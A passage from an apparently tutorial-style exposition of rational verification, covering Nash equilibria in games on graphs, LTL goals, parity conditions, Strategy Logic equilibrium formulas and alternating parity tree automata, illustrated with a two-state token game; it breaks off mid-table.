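# Rational verification of multi-agent systems with alternating tree automata

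## What is being checked, and the notions needed to check it

Rational verification is the problem of deciding whether a system of several agents will behave as its designer wants, assuming each agent acts to reach its own goal. It combines formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct, with game theory. As in formal verification, the desired behaviour is written as a formula and checked by an algorithm. The agents' behaviour is analysed using game theory's Nash equilibrium, a choice of behaviour for every agent from which no single agent gains by departing. The classic algorithm for rational verification builds an alternating parity tree automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite tree of everything the agents might do, and then tests whether the automaton accepts any tree.

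### From model checking to equilibrium checking

The older technique is model checking. An engineer describes a system as a finite directed graph whose nodes are the system's states and whose edges are the steps it can take. Where several edges leave a state, either the system has a choice or its surroundings supply an input. A run is an infinite path through this graph from the starting state. Runs are infinite because servers, controllers and protocols have no natural last step. The engineer also writes a specification φ, a formula about runs, for instance that the system never enters a crash state. The model checker decides whether φ holds on every run, and most practical tools print a run that violates φ if there is one. If ⟦P⟧ is the set of runs of a system P and ⟦φ⟧ is the set of state sequences that satisfy φ, the model checker tests whether ⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦φ⟧.

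Requiring φ on every run makes sense when the unknown part of the world has no aims. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) gives the example of an automated hydroelectric dam that must never flood. Rain may come at any moment, so a cautious engineer treats the weather as an opponent that sends rain whenever it would do harm. A controller passes only if it releases water early enough that no pattern of rain can cause a flood.

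The same demand is less suitable when the unknown part consists of other agents. Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016) argued this in *Rational Verification* for multi-agent systems, in which software components act for different owners whose interests may conflict. An engineer can treat the agents' choices as arbitrary and run an ordinary model checker. Wooldridge and colleagues accept this as legitimate, but object that many runs in the graph will never occur because some agent would have to act against its own goal to produce them. Their example is eBay, where each auction has a fixed deadline and bidders wait until the last possible moment to bid, a habit known as sniping. The rules permit both early and late bids. Only the bidders' preferences explain why late bids dominate, and a plain graph of possible bids leaves those preferences out.

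So a check over all runs can reject a sound system because of a run that no sensible agent would bring about. The weaker check, whether φ holds on at least one run, can wrongly approve a system because of a good run that no agent has any reason to produce.

*Pareto-Rational Verification* (Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines, 2022) considers a self-driving car at an intersection with two other cars, perhaps driven by humans, and a traffic-light controller. Ordinary verification needs a model of how each of the others behaves, and it may be impossible to write a faithful model of a human driver. Rational verification instead uses their goals, which are much easier to specify: get across, avoid an accident, eventually turn each light green. However, the result then depends on the assumption that they pursue those goals competently.

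Wooldridge and colleagues call the new test equilibrium checking. It keeps the graph and the specification φ, adds a goal for each agent, and checks whether φ holds on some, or on all, of the runs that arise from Nash equilibria. If φ holds on every run of the system, it holds on every equilibrium run, and if it holds on no run, it holds on no equilibrium run. Ordinary model checking can detect both of these cases with far less computation, so the equilibrium test is worth running only when some runs satisfy φ and others violate it.

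One root of the idea is the Boolean game, in which each player controls some true-or-false variables and wants a given logical formula to be true. *Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives* (2020) describes the later version with infinitely many rounds, where the goals are formulas about the whole infinite sequence. Another root is synthesis, in which an algorithm constructs a system from its specification instead of checking an existing one. Work on synthesis traditionally assumed a hostile environment, in which everyone who interacts with the system works together to make it fail. In *Rational Synthesis*, Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009) replaced that environment with agents who have their own objectives.

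Their example is a network of two peers. Each wants to download infinitely often and gains nothing from uploading, but a download succeeds only while the other peer uploads. Against a hostile partner, peer 0 cannot guarantee its goal, since the partner can refuse ever to upload. Suppose instead that peer 0 announces a tit-for-tat rule, uploading at the first step and from then on exactly when peer 1 uploaded one step earlier. After the first step, peer 1 can download only if it uploaded one step earlier. To download infinitely often, it must therefore upload infinitely often, so peer 0, which always tries to download, reaches its goal too. If both peers follow the rule, both reach their goals and neither has a reason to change.

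Fisman and colleagues use published technical standards to explain why real agents should be in equilibrium. A programmer who implements a standard tends to assume that the programs at the other end implement it too, and if the standard is a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by writing a program that departs from it. This is a good argument for protocols that everyone can read in advance, but a weaker one for agents that meet without any common document.

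### Games, strategies and equilibria

The formal object is a game on a graph with a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a set of agents. Each agent has some available actions in each state, and a transition function maps the current state and one action per agent to the next state.

When moves are simultaneous, each agent chooses without seeing what the others choose at that step. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two robots on a four-by-four grid with obstacles. At every step each robot must move one square, and each wants to reach the corner opposite its own. The designer wants them never to crash, which is not a goal of either robot. In one layout, no equilibrium gets both robots to their goal corners without a crash, because one of them has no spot where it can shuttle back and forth while the other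 passes. With the obstacles placed differently, both have such a spot and a safe equilibrium exists. The agents' goals and the designer's specification are separate inputs to the check.

In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one agent, who alone chooses the next state. Brice compares this to a board game in which all the players move one shared token. Turn-based games are a special case of simultaneous games, where at each state every agent except the owner has only one action.

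A *play*, called a run in model checking, is an infinite sequence of states that the transitions allow. A *history* is a finite prefix of a play. A *strategy* is a rule that gives an agent's next action after every history; in a turn-based game, it needs to cover only the histories that end in a state the agent owns. Strategies here are pure, meaning that they don't use randomness. Once every agent has a strategy, the game has exactly one play, called the *outcome*.

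A strategy also specifies what the agent does after histories that never occur if every agent follows its strategy. A *deviation* is one agent's switch to another strategy while the others keep theirs, and it leads to those histories. Whether the agent benefits from switching depends on what the other agents' strategies prescribe there.

Goals are yes-or-no: a play either satisfies an agent's goal or does not, and the agent cares about nothing else. Write σ for a choice of strategies, one per agent, and γᵢ for the goal of agent i. Then σ is a *Nash equilibrium* if there is no agent i with both of these properties:

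- the outcome of σ fails γᵢ;
- some deviation by agent i alone leads to an outcome that satisfies γᵢ.

An agent whose goal holds on the outcome gains nothing by deviating, so we need to check only the agents whose goals fail. For each such agent, we must show that no deviation would achieve its goal.

Wooldridge and colleagues use a stricter version of the two-peer network, in which a peer may upload or download at a given step but not both. Suppose both peers upload at the first step and then alternate. They always download at the same time, so neither ever receives anything. This is not an equilibrium, because either peer could shift its schedule by one step and download while the other uploads. If both peers only ever download, neither receives anything, but this is an equilibrium because no change by one peer can make the other upload. Both would do better if they changed together, but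 Nash equilibrium considers only deviations by individual players, as *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) emphasises.

The game also has equilibria in which both peers succeed, and others in which only one does. Wooldridge and colleagues seem to have overlooked the latter, since they say that in every equilibrium either everyone fails or everyone succeeds. Suppose peer 0 only downloads and peer 1 only uploads. Peer 0 achieves its goal. Peer 1 does not, but it cannot make peer 0 upload by changing its own strategy, so it has no profitable deviation and the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. With yes-or-no goals, an agent that cannot win is indifferent among all its strategies, including those that help other agents. Checking what holds in *every* equilibrium therefore has to include these one-sided cases.

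Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose two agents simultaneously pick heads or tails at the first step. One wants the picks to match and the other wants them to differ. Whatever they pick, the loser would have won by picking the other side. Nash's existence theorem guarantees an equilibrium only when players may randomise. But turn-based games with yes-or-no goals of the kinds used below always have an equilibrium, by a result that Brice cites.

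### Goals as formulas and as colours

Goals and specifications need a precise language, and the usual one is linear temporal logic, LTL for short, which Amir Pnueli proposed for the purpose in 1977. It starts from basic facts that are true or false in each state, combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds four operators about time:

- **X** p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- **F** p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
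- **G** p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
- p **U** q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

If p holds at only the first two steps of a play and q holds from the third step onwards, then **X** p, **F** q and p **U** q are true at the start of the play, while **X** q and **G** p are false. The operators **X** and **U** would suffice, since **F** p is equivalent to true **U** p, and **G** p is equivalent to ¬**F** ¬p.

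**GF** p means that at every point of the play p holds now or later, so p holds infinitely often. **FG** p means that from some point on p always holds. On the play just described, **FG** q is true and **GF** p is false. The goal of peer 0 in the network is **GF** (d₀ ∧ u₁), where d₀ stands for "peer 0 tries to download" and u₁ for "peer 1 tries to upload". The designer's wish that a system never crash is written **G** ¬crash.

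Automata and graph algorithms use a different description, the parity condition, which assigns every state a whole number called a colour or priority. A play satisfies the condition if the smallest number it visits infinitely often is even. Numbers that occur only finitely often are ignored, so no finite beginning of a play can affect whether it satisfies the condition.

The rule ranks demands by priority. Brice gives the example of a delivery robot that serves a castle with a premium subscription and an ordinary apartment block. If parcels for the castle keep arriving forever, the robot must deliver to the castle infinitely often, and that is enough. If they stop arriving, the same duty applies to the apartment block. If both kinds stop, the robot has nothing left to do. When one event happens at a time, five colours can express these requirements: 0 for a delivery to the castle, 1 for the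 arrival of a castle parcel, 2 for a delivery to the block, 3 for the arrival of a parcel for the block, and 4 for everything else. Each odd number marks a demand, and the even number just below it marks the delivery that meets it. The smallest number that recurs infinitely often decides the outcome, so if castle parcels keep arriving but deliveries to the castle stop, the robot fails whatever happens at the block. With only the colours 0 and 1, the condition is to visit a state of colour 0 infinitely often, which is called the Büchi condition.

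### Measures of difficulty

Computer scientists sort problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the length n of the input. Six labels recur in this subject:

- **PTIME** (or P): an algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in n.
- **NP**: for every "yes" there is a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, though finding it may take much longer.
- **PSPACE**: polynomial memory is enough, with no limit on time.
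- **EXPTIME**: time 2^p(n) is enough, for some polynomial p.
- **2EXPTIME**: time 2^(2^p(n)) is enough, for some polynomial p.
- **Non-elementary**: no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it is one of the hardest problems in that class. The steps between these classes are large. For n = 10, 2ⁿ is 1,024, while 2^(2ⁿ) has 309 digits.

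Model checking is low on this scale. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) gives polynomial space for LTL and polynomial time for computation tree logic, whose formulas describe branching futures instead of the single runs described by LTL. For LTL, the time grows linearly with the graph and exponentially with the formula, which is manageable because engineers mostly write short formulas. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues report in *On computational tractability for rational verification* that rational verification with LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial or even single exponential time. These labels describe the worst case. Brice warns that they give only a partial view of practical difficulty, and that people use many exponential-time algorithms in real applications.

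### The token game

One small turn-based game will serve as the running example. It has two states, a and b, and a token that starts at a. Agent 1 owns a and agent 2 owns b. At each step the owner of the current state either keeps the token, so that it stays where it is, or passes it to the other state. Agent 1 wants the token to be at a infinitely often, and agent 2 wants it at b infinitely often. The designer wants both:

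- goal of agent 1: γ₁ = **GF** a
- goal of agent 2: γ₂ = **GF** b
- specification: φ = **GF** a ∧ **GF** b

Suppose agent 1's strategy is to keep the token once at the start and pass it at every later opportunity, while agent 2 always passes. The outcome is a, a, b, a, b, a, b and so on. Another strategy for agent 1 is to count how often the token has been at b and keep it for that many steps before passing. Infinitely many histories end in a, and agent 1 can choose independently between two options after each one. Each agent therefore has uncountably many strategies even in this tiny game, so no algorithm can try them one by one.

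Both agents' goals are Büchi conditions. Colouring a with 0 and b with 1 expresses agent 1's goal, and swapping the colours expresses agent 2's. No colouring of the two states expresses the specification φ. A play that stays at a for ever violates φ, so a would need an odd colour, and by the same reasoning so would b. But then a play that visits both infinitely often would have an odd minimum colour and fail, although this is what φ requires. Expressing φ as a parity condition therefore requires adding memory to the two states, which an automaton provides.

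An ordinary model checker rejects this system because the run a, a, a, …, in which agent 1 keeps the token forever, violates φ. The alternating run a, b, a, b, … satisfies φ. The graph alone therefore does not determine the answer, which depends on which of these plays the two agents can sustain as equilibria.

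## Stating the question and writing it as a formula

The designer of the token game might publish a protocol in which whoever holds the token passes it on at once. The question of whether the agents would follow it has at least four precise versions, and their answers can differ for the same game.

- **Membership**: given a game and one strategy for each agent, is this choice of strategies a Nash equilibrium?
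- **Existence**, or Non-Emptiness: does the game have any Nash equilibrium?
- The **some-equilibrium question**, or E-Nash: does the specification φ hold on the outcome of at least one Nash equilibrium?
- The **every-equilibrium question**, or A-Nash: does φ hold on the outcomes of all Nash equilibria?

Membership is closest to the literal wording. If always passing is an equilibrium, an agent that expects the other to follow the protocol has no reason to deviate from it. But the game may have other equilibria, and the definition doesn't specify how the agents choose among them. E-Nash suits a designer who can announce a protocol that everyone reads, because one good equilibrium is then enough. A-Nash is the better question for a designer who releases the system without a recommendation or doubts that anyone will follow one.

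Two protocols can have the same outcome although only one of them is an equilibrium. In the stricter two-peer network, both peers always downloading is an equilibrium. If peer 1 instead downloads until peer 0 first uploads, and uploads forever after that, the outcome is the same, since peer 0 never uploads. But peer 0 could now upload once and then download successfully at every later step, so this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium.

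A computer needs a finite description of the protocol, usually one finite-state machine per agent that reads the play and outputs the next action. For LTL goals, Gutierrez and colleagues note in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* that an agent can achieve with such a machine whatever it can achieve with unlimited memory. We can test the protocol by running the machines of all agents except agent i alongside the game graph. The only choices left are agent i's, so agent i can achieve γᵢ by deviating exactly when some path of the combined graph satisfies γᵢ. An ordinary model checker can decide this for each agent whose goal fails on the outcome. The other three problems don't provide fixed strategies.

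Existence is the special case of E-Nash in which φ is always true. Conversely, Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge reduce E-Nash to existence in *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification*. They add two agents who play a version of the heads-or-tails game. One sets a variable p and has the goal φ ∨ (p ↔ q), and the other sets q and has the goal φ ∨ ¬(p ↔ q). If φ holds on the outcome, both new agents achieve their goals. If φ fails, exactly one of them loses, and it would have won by setting its variable the other way at the first step. The enlarged game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original game has one that satisfies φ.

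This construction relies on simultaneous moves. Turn-based games with the goals used here always have an equilibrium, so the existence question is trivial for them, but the answer to E-Nash can still be yes or no.

### Every equilibrium, and no equilibrium

An algorithm for E-Nash also solves A-Nash. Write NE(G) for the set of Nash equilibria of a game G, and ρ(σ) for the outcome of a choice of strategies σ. The following statements are equivalent:

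1. A-Nash holds for G and φ.
2. Every σ in NE(G) has an outcome ρ(σ) that satisfies φ.
3. No σ in NE(G) has an outcome that violates φ.
4. No σ in NE(G) has an outcome that satisfies ¬φ.
5. E-Nash fails for G and ¬φ.

We can replace "violates φ" with "satisfies ¬φ" because an outcome is a single play, which satisfies exactly one of φ and ¬φ. We can therefore decide A-Nash for φ by running the E-Nash algorithm on ¬φ and reversing the answer. Any equilibrium the algorithm finds is a counterexample that the designer can inspect.

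The proof also covers games without equilibria, where the result is easy to misread. In the heads-or-tails game, A-Nash holds for "the picks match", "the picks differ" and every other formula, because there is no equilibrium that could violate the formula. A designer who ran only this test would see the system pass, even though at least one player has a reason to change strategy whatever strategies the players choose. Gao and colleagues call such a game inherently unstable.

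So a positive answer to A-Nash means little unless an equilibrium is known to exist. Running E-Nash once on φ and once on ¬φ answers both A-Nash and the existence question, since every equilibrium outcome satisfies one of the two formulas.

| E-Nash for φ | E-Nash for ¬φ | Equilibria of the game | A-Nash for φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | at least one exists, and all satisfy φ | holds |
| yes | yes | some satisfy φ and others violate it | fails |
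| no | yes | at least one exists, and all violate φ | fails |
| no | no | none | holds trivially |

### The token game by hand

The token game is small enough to solve without an algorithm. Agent 1, who moves first, wants **GF** a, and agent 2 wants **GF** b. Every play falls into one of four cases:

- *The token stays at a for ever.* Agent 2's goal fails, but agent 2 never gets to move, so no change in its strategy makes any difference. This is an equilibrium outcome.
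- *The token visits b at least once, but only finitely often.* Agent 2's goal fails, and agent 2 could have achieved it by keeping the token the first time it arrived. This is not an equilibrium outcome.
- *The token eventually stays at b for ever.* Agent 1's goal fails, and agent 1 could have achieved it by never passing the token in the first place. This is not an equilibrium outcome either.
- *The token visits both states infinitely often.* Both goals hold and nobody has anything to gain, so any strategies that produce such a play form an equilibrium.

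The equilibrium outcomes are therefore "a for ever" and every play that visits both states infinitely often. Always passing the token is an equilibrium, so the answer to the membership question is yes. The same protocol is a witness that E-Nash holds for the specification φ = **GF** a ∧ **GF** b. A-Nash fails for φ because agent 1 may keep the token for ever.

An ordinary model checker rejects **GF** a because the token can reach b and stay there. Restricting attention to equilibria rules out such runs, so **GF** a holds in every equilibrium. This is because agent 1 moves first and can always secure its goal. Agent 2 has no such guarantee, although the rules are otherwise symmetric.

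If agent 2 always passes, agent 1 reaches its goal whether it shares or not, so it gains nothing from hoarding. The strategies still form an equilibrium because agent 1, whose goal is yes-or-no, wouldn't gain from sharing either. A designer who believes that agents share when sharing doesn't hurt them may find the negative answer too strict, but that belief is an assumption beyond the agents' stated goals.

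Changing the goals removes the problem. Gao and colleagues describe a larger, similar game in which three agents in a ring pass a token that lets its holder enter a critical region, a part of a program that only one process may execute at a time. An agent can stay in the region as long as it likes, but each agent's goal is to be without the token infinitely often. An agent that stays for ever fails to meet this goal, which it could achieve by leaving. In every equilibrium, therefore, the token keeps circulating and each agent gets its turn infinitely often.

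The same change works with two agents. Suppose the goals are exchanged, so that agent 1's goal is **GF** b and agent 2's is **GF** a. An agent that keeps the token forever now fails, but it could succeed by always passing. The only remaining equilibrium outcomes are the plays that visit both states infinitely often, and A-Nash holds for φ. A designer can use this remedy for software components whose goals they set, but not for agents that already have their own goals.

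### Modelling choices that change the answer

**Order of moves.** Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, model paper, rock, scissors as a game that repeats after every draw and ends in a permanent win for Alice or Bob. Each wants to win eventually. With simultaneous moves the game has no equilibrium, because each player's strategy fixes a first move, and whoever fails to win could have won by playing the move that beats the other's first move. If Alice moves first and Bob sees her move, an equilibrium exists, because Bob can always play the winning reply and Alice can do nothing about it. Modelling simultaneous moves as a sequence can thus give one agent an advantage that it lacks in the real system.

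**Memory.** Suppose the designer of the token game wants the token to rest at a for two consecutive steps infinitely often, and also to visit b infinitely often: **GF** (a ∧ **X** a) ∧ **GF** b. E-Nash holds for this specification, because both goals hold when agent 1 keeps the token once after each arrival and then passes it, and agent 2 always passes. E-Nash fails if strategies may depend only on the current state, because agent 1 must then either always keep the token or always pass it, and neither produces the required play. This matters in practice because the model checker MCMAS supports only memoryless strategies, as Gutierrez and colleagues point out when comparing it with their own tool.

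A strategy responds to the past, which can mean the sequence of states, the sequence of joint actions, or only the sequence of state labels. A state's label is the set of basic facts true in it. Most of the literature uses states. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues found in *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) that this convention conflicts with a routine optimisation in verification.

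The optimisation uses bisimilarity. Two game graphs are *bisimilar* if their states can be related so that the two starting states are related, related states have the same label, and the same joint action leads from related states to related states. Bisimilar graphs satisfy the same LTL formulas. Model checkers therefore merge states with identical futures, which can shrink the graph without changing any ordinary verification result.

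The equilibria may change, however. In a three-player example by Gutierrez and colleagues, players 1 and 2 each have a safe first move. If both make it, the game goes to a dead end where neither of two facts, p and q, ever holds. If only player 1 departs from the safe move, the game goes to a state s, and if only player 2 does, it goes to a different state s′. The game continues in the same way from both states. Player 3 picks player 1 or player 2 as an opponent, and the two simultaneously each choose one of two letters. If the letters differ, p becomes true if the opponent is player 1, and q becomes true if it is player 2. If the letters match, the game goes to the dead end. Player 1 wants p to hold eventually, player 2 wants q to hold eventually, and player 3 wants neither ever to hold.

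When s and s′ are separate, player 3 has an effective threat. At s it selects player 2 as its opponent, so player 1 cannot obtain p by going there. At s′ it selects player 1, so player 2 cannot obtain q. Neither gains by deviating, so going straight to the dead end is an equilibrium.

When s and s′ are merged, a strategy that depends only on states has to select one opponent at the merged state, no matter who caused the detour. Because player 3's strategy is fixed, the selected player can depart from the safe move and then choose the letter that differs from player 3's, so the dead end is no longer an equilibrium outcome. Gutierrez and colleagues check the remaining cases and find that the merged game has no equilibrium.

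What strategies can observe decides the result for each version of the game:

| Strategies observe | s and s′ separate | s and s′ merged |
|---|---|---|
| states | equilibrium exists | no equilibrium |
| joint actions | equilibrium exists | equilibrium exists |
| labels | no equilibrium | no equilibrium |

If strategies depend on actions, player 3 knows who departed even after the merger, but if they depend on labels, player 3 cannot distinguish s from s′ even before the merger. Under both conventions, the answer is independent of how the engineer draws the graph, which Gutierrez and colleagues prove for all bisimilar games. But the two conventions give opposite answers here, so an engineer cannot use this independence to choose between them. The right choice depends on whether the real agents can see one another's actions.

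One common case where strategies that observe states are safe is a game with two players and temporal-logic goals. A pair of strategies is then an equilibrium exactly when no player whose goal fails could achieve it by changing strategy while the other player's strategy stays fixed. With only two players, it is always clear whom to punish. Observing states is no longer safe if the goals can refer to actions as well as labels, and Gutierrez and colleagues give a two-player counterexample for that case. It is safe in the token game, because the two states have different labels and the sequence of states reveals every decision to keep or pass the token.

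### Compact descriptions

Engineers seldom list states one by one. A common input format is the Simple Reactive Modules Language, in which each agent is a module that controls some true-or-false variables. A module consists of *guarded commands*, each with a condition and an update. When the condition holds, the agent may choose that update. If no condition holds, its variables keep their values. The token game needs one variable per agent, with the token at a when the variables are equal and at b when they differ:

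```
module agent1 controls x1
  init
    true       ~>  x1' := false
  update
    x1 = x2    ~>  x1' := x1          (keep)
    x1 = x2    ~>  x1' := not x1      (pass)

module agent2 controls x2
  init
    true       ~>  x2' := false
  update
    x1 ≠ x2    ~>  x2' := x2          (keep)
    x1 ≠ x2    ~>  x2' := not x2      (pass)
```

The prime marks the value at the next step. Both variables start false, so the token starts at a. The game is turn-based because only agent 1 has a choice while the variables are equal, and only agent 2 has one while they differ. The goals become **GF** (x1 = x2) and **GF** (x1 ≠ x2).

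These modules generate four states, one for each pair of values, while the original graph has two. If we label states only with the position of the token, the two graphs are bisimilar. We can still see each decision to keep or pass the token in the sequence of states, so the strategies of the two versions correspond one to one, and all four questions have the same answers in both.

A module description with k variables can generate up to 2ᵏ states, but the description is not always much smaller than the state space. Gao and colleagues consider an agent that may set its variables freely at every step. In reactive modules, this agent needs a separate command for each combination of values, so two variables require four commands and k variables require 2ᵏ. An iterated Boolean game, in which every agent may always set its own variables freely, describes this agent by listing its variables. But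 it cannot restrict an agent's choices, so it cannot represent the ring of three agents directly.

### A language with strategies in it

An LTL formula describes a play. Nash equilibrium also involves the plays that would have resulted from other strategies, so to state it as a formula we need a language that can refer to strategies. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced one in 2007 under the name Strategy Logic, for turn-based games with two players. Mogavero and colleagues extended it to any number of agents and to simultaneous moves. Their version adds three constructs to LTL:

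- ∃x ψ: there is a strategy x for which ψ holds.
- ∀x ψ: ψ holds for all strategies x.
- (i, x) ψ: ψ holds when agent i plays strategy x.

Mogavero and colleagues write ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ for ∃x and ⟦x⟧ for ∀x. The full grammar, for a basic fact p, a variable x and an agent i, is

ψ ::= p | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | **X** ψ | ψ **U** ψ | ∃x ψ | ∀x ψ | (i, x) ψ.

A formula is true or false at a state s under an *assignment* χ, which records the strategies given so far to variables and agents. The formula ∃x ψ is true if we can give x a strategy that makes ψ true. The formula (i, x) ψ is true if ψ is true after we give agent i the strategy recorded for x. When every agent has a strategy, the game has a single outcome from s, and **X** and **U** have their usual LTL meanings along that outcome. As the play advances, each strategy continues from the history already played.

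Choosing a strategy and giving it to an agent are separate operations, so two agents can share one. In the token game, the formula

∃x (1, x)(2, x)(**GF** a ∧ **GF** b)

is true because the single rule "always pass" works for both agents. The version by Chatterjee and colleagues did not allow such sharing. An agent can also receive a new strategy inside the formula. In (1, x)(2, y)(2, z) ψ, agent 2 ends up playing z while agent 1 still plays x, so the inner binding (2, z) represents a deviation by agent 2.

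The order of the quantifiers matters. In the heads-or-tails game, suppose agent 1 wants the picks to match. Then ∀y ∃x (1, x)(2, y) match is true, because x may depend on y, but ∃x ∀y (1, x)(2, y) match is false, because no single pick matches both of agent 2's possible picks. In the first formula, x may depend on all of y, including what y prescribes for later steps and for histories that never occur. The definition of Nash equilibrium likewise lets a deviating agent choose its strategy knowing the other agents' full strategies.

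The *alternation number* of a formula is the largest number of switches between ∃ and ∀ in any chain of nested quantifiers. A negation between two quantifiers exchanges ∃ and ∀, so ∃x ¬∃y counts as one switch. A subformula that does not refer to strategies chosen outside it has its own count, which does not add to the outer one.

### The equilibrium formulas

Suppose that every agent already has a strategy. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each agent that could achieve its goal by deviating achieves it anyway. Mogavero and colleagues express this condition for n agents as

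ψ_NE = ⋀ᵢ ( ∃y (i, y) γᵢ → γᵢ ),

where ⋀ᵢ joins the conditions for agents 1 to n with "and". The γᵢ on the right refers to the outcome of the present strategies. On the left, agent i switches to y while all the others keep theirs, and γᵢ refers to the outcome of that deviation.

The ∃ in this formula is misleading, since it stands on the left of an implication. Gao and colleagues use the equivalent form

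ψ_NE = ⋀ᵢ ( ¬γᵢ → ∀y (i, y) ¬γᵢ ),

in which every agent whose goal fails would also fail under all its other strategies. This version makes the universal quantifier visible. It also matches the definition of equilibrium given earlier.

Abbreviate the bindings (1, x₁)(2, x₂)…(n, xₙ) as β. The four questions become:

| Question | Formula | Alternation number |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | ψ_NE, with the agents bound to the given protocol | 0 |
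| Existence | ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ β ψ_NE | 1 |
| E-Nash | ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ β (ψ_NE ∧ φ) | 1 |
| A-Nash | ∀x₁ … ∀xₙ β (ψ_NE → φ) | 1 |

For existence and E-Nash, the switch is from strategies x₁ to xₙ that must exist to deviations y that must all fail. For A-Nash, the order is reversed. The implication ψ_NE → φ is equivalent to ¬ψ_NE ∨ φ, and ¬ψ_NE means that some agent has a profitable deviation. The formula therefore requires that, for all strategies x₁ to xₙ, either φ holds or such a deviation exists. Negating the A-Nash formula gives ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ β (ψ_NE ∧ ¬φ), which is E-Nash for ¬φ, as expected from the duality proved above.

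The number of agents does not affect the alternation number, because the agents' strategies form one block of quantifiers of the same kind. This helps because each further alternation can add another exponential to the complexity of checking. A problem with a leader may need one further alternation.

In the token game we can simplify ψ_NE by hand. Agent 1 can always achieve **GF** a by keeping the token from the start, so ∃y (1, y) **GF** a is true whatever agent 2 plays. The condition for agent 1 reduces to **GF** a. Agent 2 can achieve **GF** b by deviating exactly when agent 1 passes the token at least once, because agent 2 can then keep it. The condition for agent 2 therefore reduces to **G** a ∨ **GF** b: either the token never leaves a, or it visits b infinitely often. Together the two conditions give

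**G** a ∨ (**GF** a ∧ **GF** b),

which describes exactly the outcomes found by hand. All strategy quantifiers have disappeared. This works because in the token game the outcome alone determines whether a choice of strategies is an equilibrium. The two-peer example shows that in other games it does not.

Mogavero and colleagues apply the formula to a repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two accomplices separately, and each can stay silent or testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free for good and the other goes to jail. If both testify, both go to jail, and if both stay silent, they remain free until the next round of questioning. Each wants only to remain free forever. If both always stay silent, ψ_NE is satisfied because both goals hold. It is also satisfied if both testify in the first round, because an accomplice who alone switched to silence would still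 go to jail. E-Nash therefore holds for "both remain free" and A-Nash fails, as in the token game. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, an accomplice does better by testifying against a silent partner. Testifying has no such advantage here, because each goal is either met or not, and leaving the police station sooner makes no difference to whether it is met.

### Why ATL* is not enough

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL*), an older logic of strategic ability, has a single strategic construct, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ. It means that the agents in the set A have strategies that make ψ true whatever the other agents do. In Strategy Logic, this is a block of ∃ quantifiers for the agents in A, followed by a block of ∀ quantifiers for the rest. An ATL* formula does not name the strategies, so a later part of the formula cannot refer back to them.

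This is a serious obstacle for Nash equilibrium. The formula ⟨⟨2⟩⟩γ₂ → γ₂ (if agent 2 can achieve its goal, it does) does not capture the condition for agent 2, because ⟨⟨2⟩⟩γ₂ requires success against *every* strategy of agent 1. The condition should depend only on whether agent 2 could succeed against the strategy agent 1 is actually playing. In the token game, for example, the formula wrongly accepts the play a, b, a, a, a, …. At the start ⟨⟨2⟩⟩**GF** b is false, because agent 1 could have kept the token, so the implication holds. But agent 1 did pass the token, and agent 2 could have achieved its goal by keeping it.

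The three-player example shows that, when strategies observe states, no other ATL* formula can express that an equilibrium exists either. The game with separate states s and s′ has an equilibrium, but the bisimilar game with the merged state has none. ATL* formulas have the same truth value in bisimilar games, so none can be true in the first game and false in the second. This is consistent with a remark by Gutierrez and colleagues that ATL* can express Nash equilibria "only up to bisimilarity".

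The Strategy Logic formula for existence distinguishes the two games, so under the usual convention, merging bisimilar states can change whether a Strategy Logic formula holds. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for any formula of the logic if strategies depend only on joint actions or labels. A tool that defines strategies in either of these ways can therefore merge bisimilar states before it checks any of the four formulas.

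## How an alternating parity tree automaton works

The E-Nash formula begins with "there is a strategy", and even in the token game each agent has uncountably many strategies. The histories of a game form an infinite tree, so a strategy is an infinite tree with each node labelled with an action, and a property of strategies is a set of such trees. A tree automaton is a finite description of a set of infinite trees, which lets an algorithm handle all the strategies at once.

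### The parts of the automaton

An alternating parity tree automaton reads a tree in which every node has one child for each direction in a finite set Δ and carries one letter from a finite alphabet Σ. A node's name is the sequence of directions that leads to it from the root. In a binary tree with directions 0 (left) and 1 (right), node 01 is the right child of the root's left child.

As Mogavero and colleagues define it, an alternating tree automaton consists of Σ, Δ and four further parts:

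- a finite set Q of states;
- an initial state;
- a transition function δ, which maps a state and a letter to a positive Boolean combination of moves;
- an acceptance condition, which here gives every state a colour. The number of colours is the *index* k of the automaton.

A move (d, s) sends a copy of the automaton, in state s, to the child in direction d. A positive Boolean combination joins moves with "and" and "or", without negation, or is just "true" or "false". For example, (0, s) ∨ (1, s) sends a copy to one of the two children, and (0, s) ∧ (1, s) sends a copy to each. The combination (0, s) ∧ (0, s′) sends two copies to the left child and none to the right. A copy that reaches "true" stops successfully, and a copy that reaches "false" fails.

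"Alternating" refers to this free mixture of "and" and "or". A *nondeterministic* tree automaton is the special case in which every transition is a choice between options that each send exactly one copy in each direction, so each node of the tree receives only one copy. A *universal* automaton uses only "and". If there is only one direction, the tree is an infinite sequence and the machine is a word automaton.

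### An example and one of its runs

Suppose each node of a binary tree is labelled with whichever of the facts p and q hold there, so its letter is one of the four subsets of {p, q}. The following automaton checks that p holds infinitely often on every branch and that q holds at least once on some branch.

| State | Colour | Transition |
|---|---|---|
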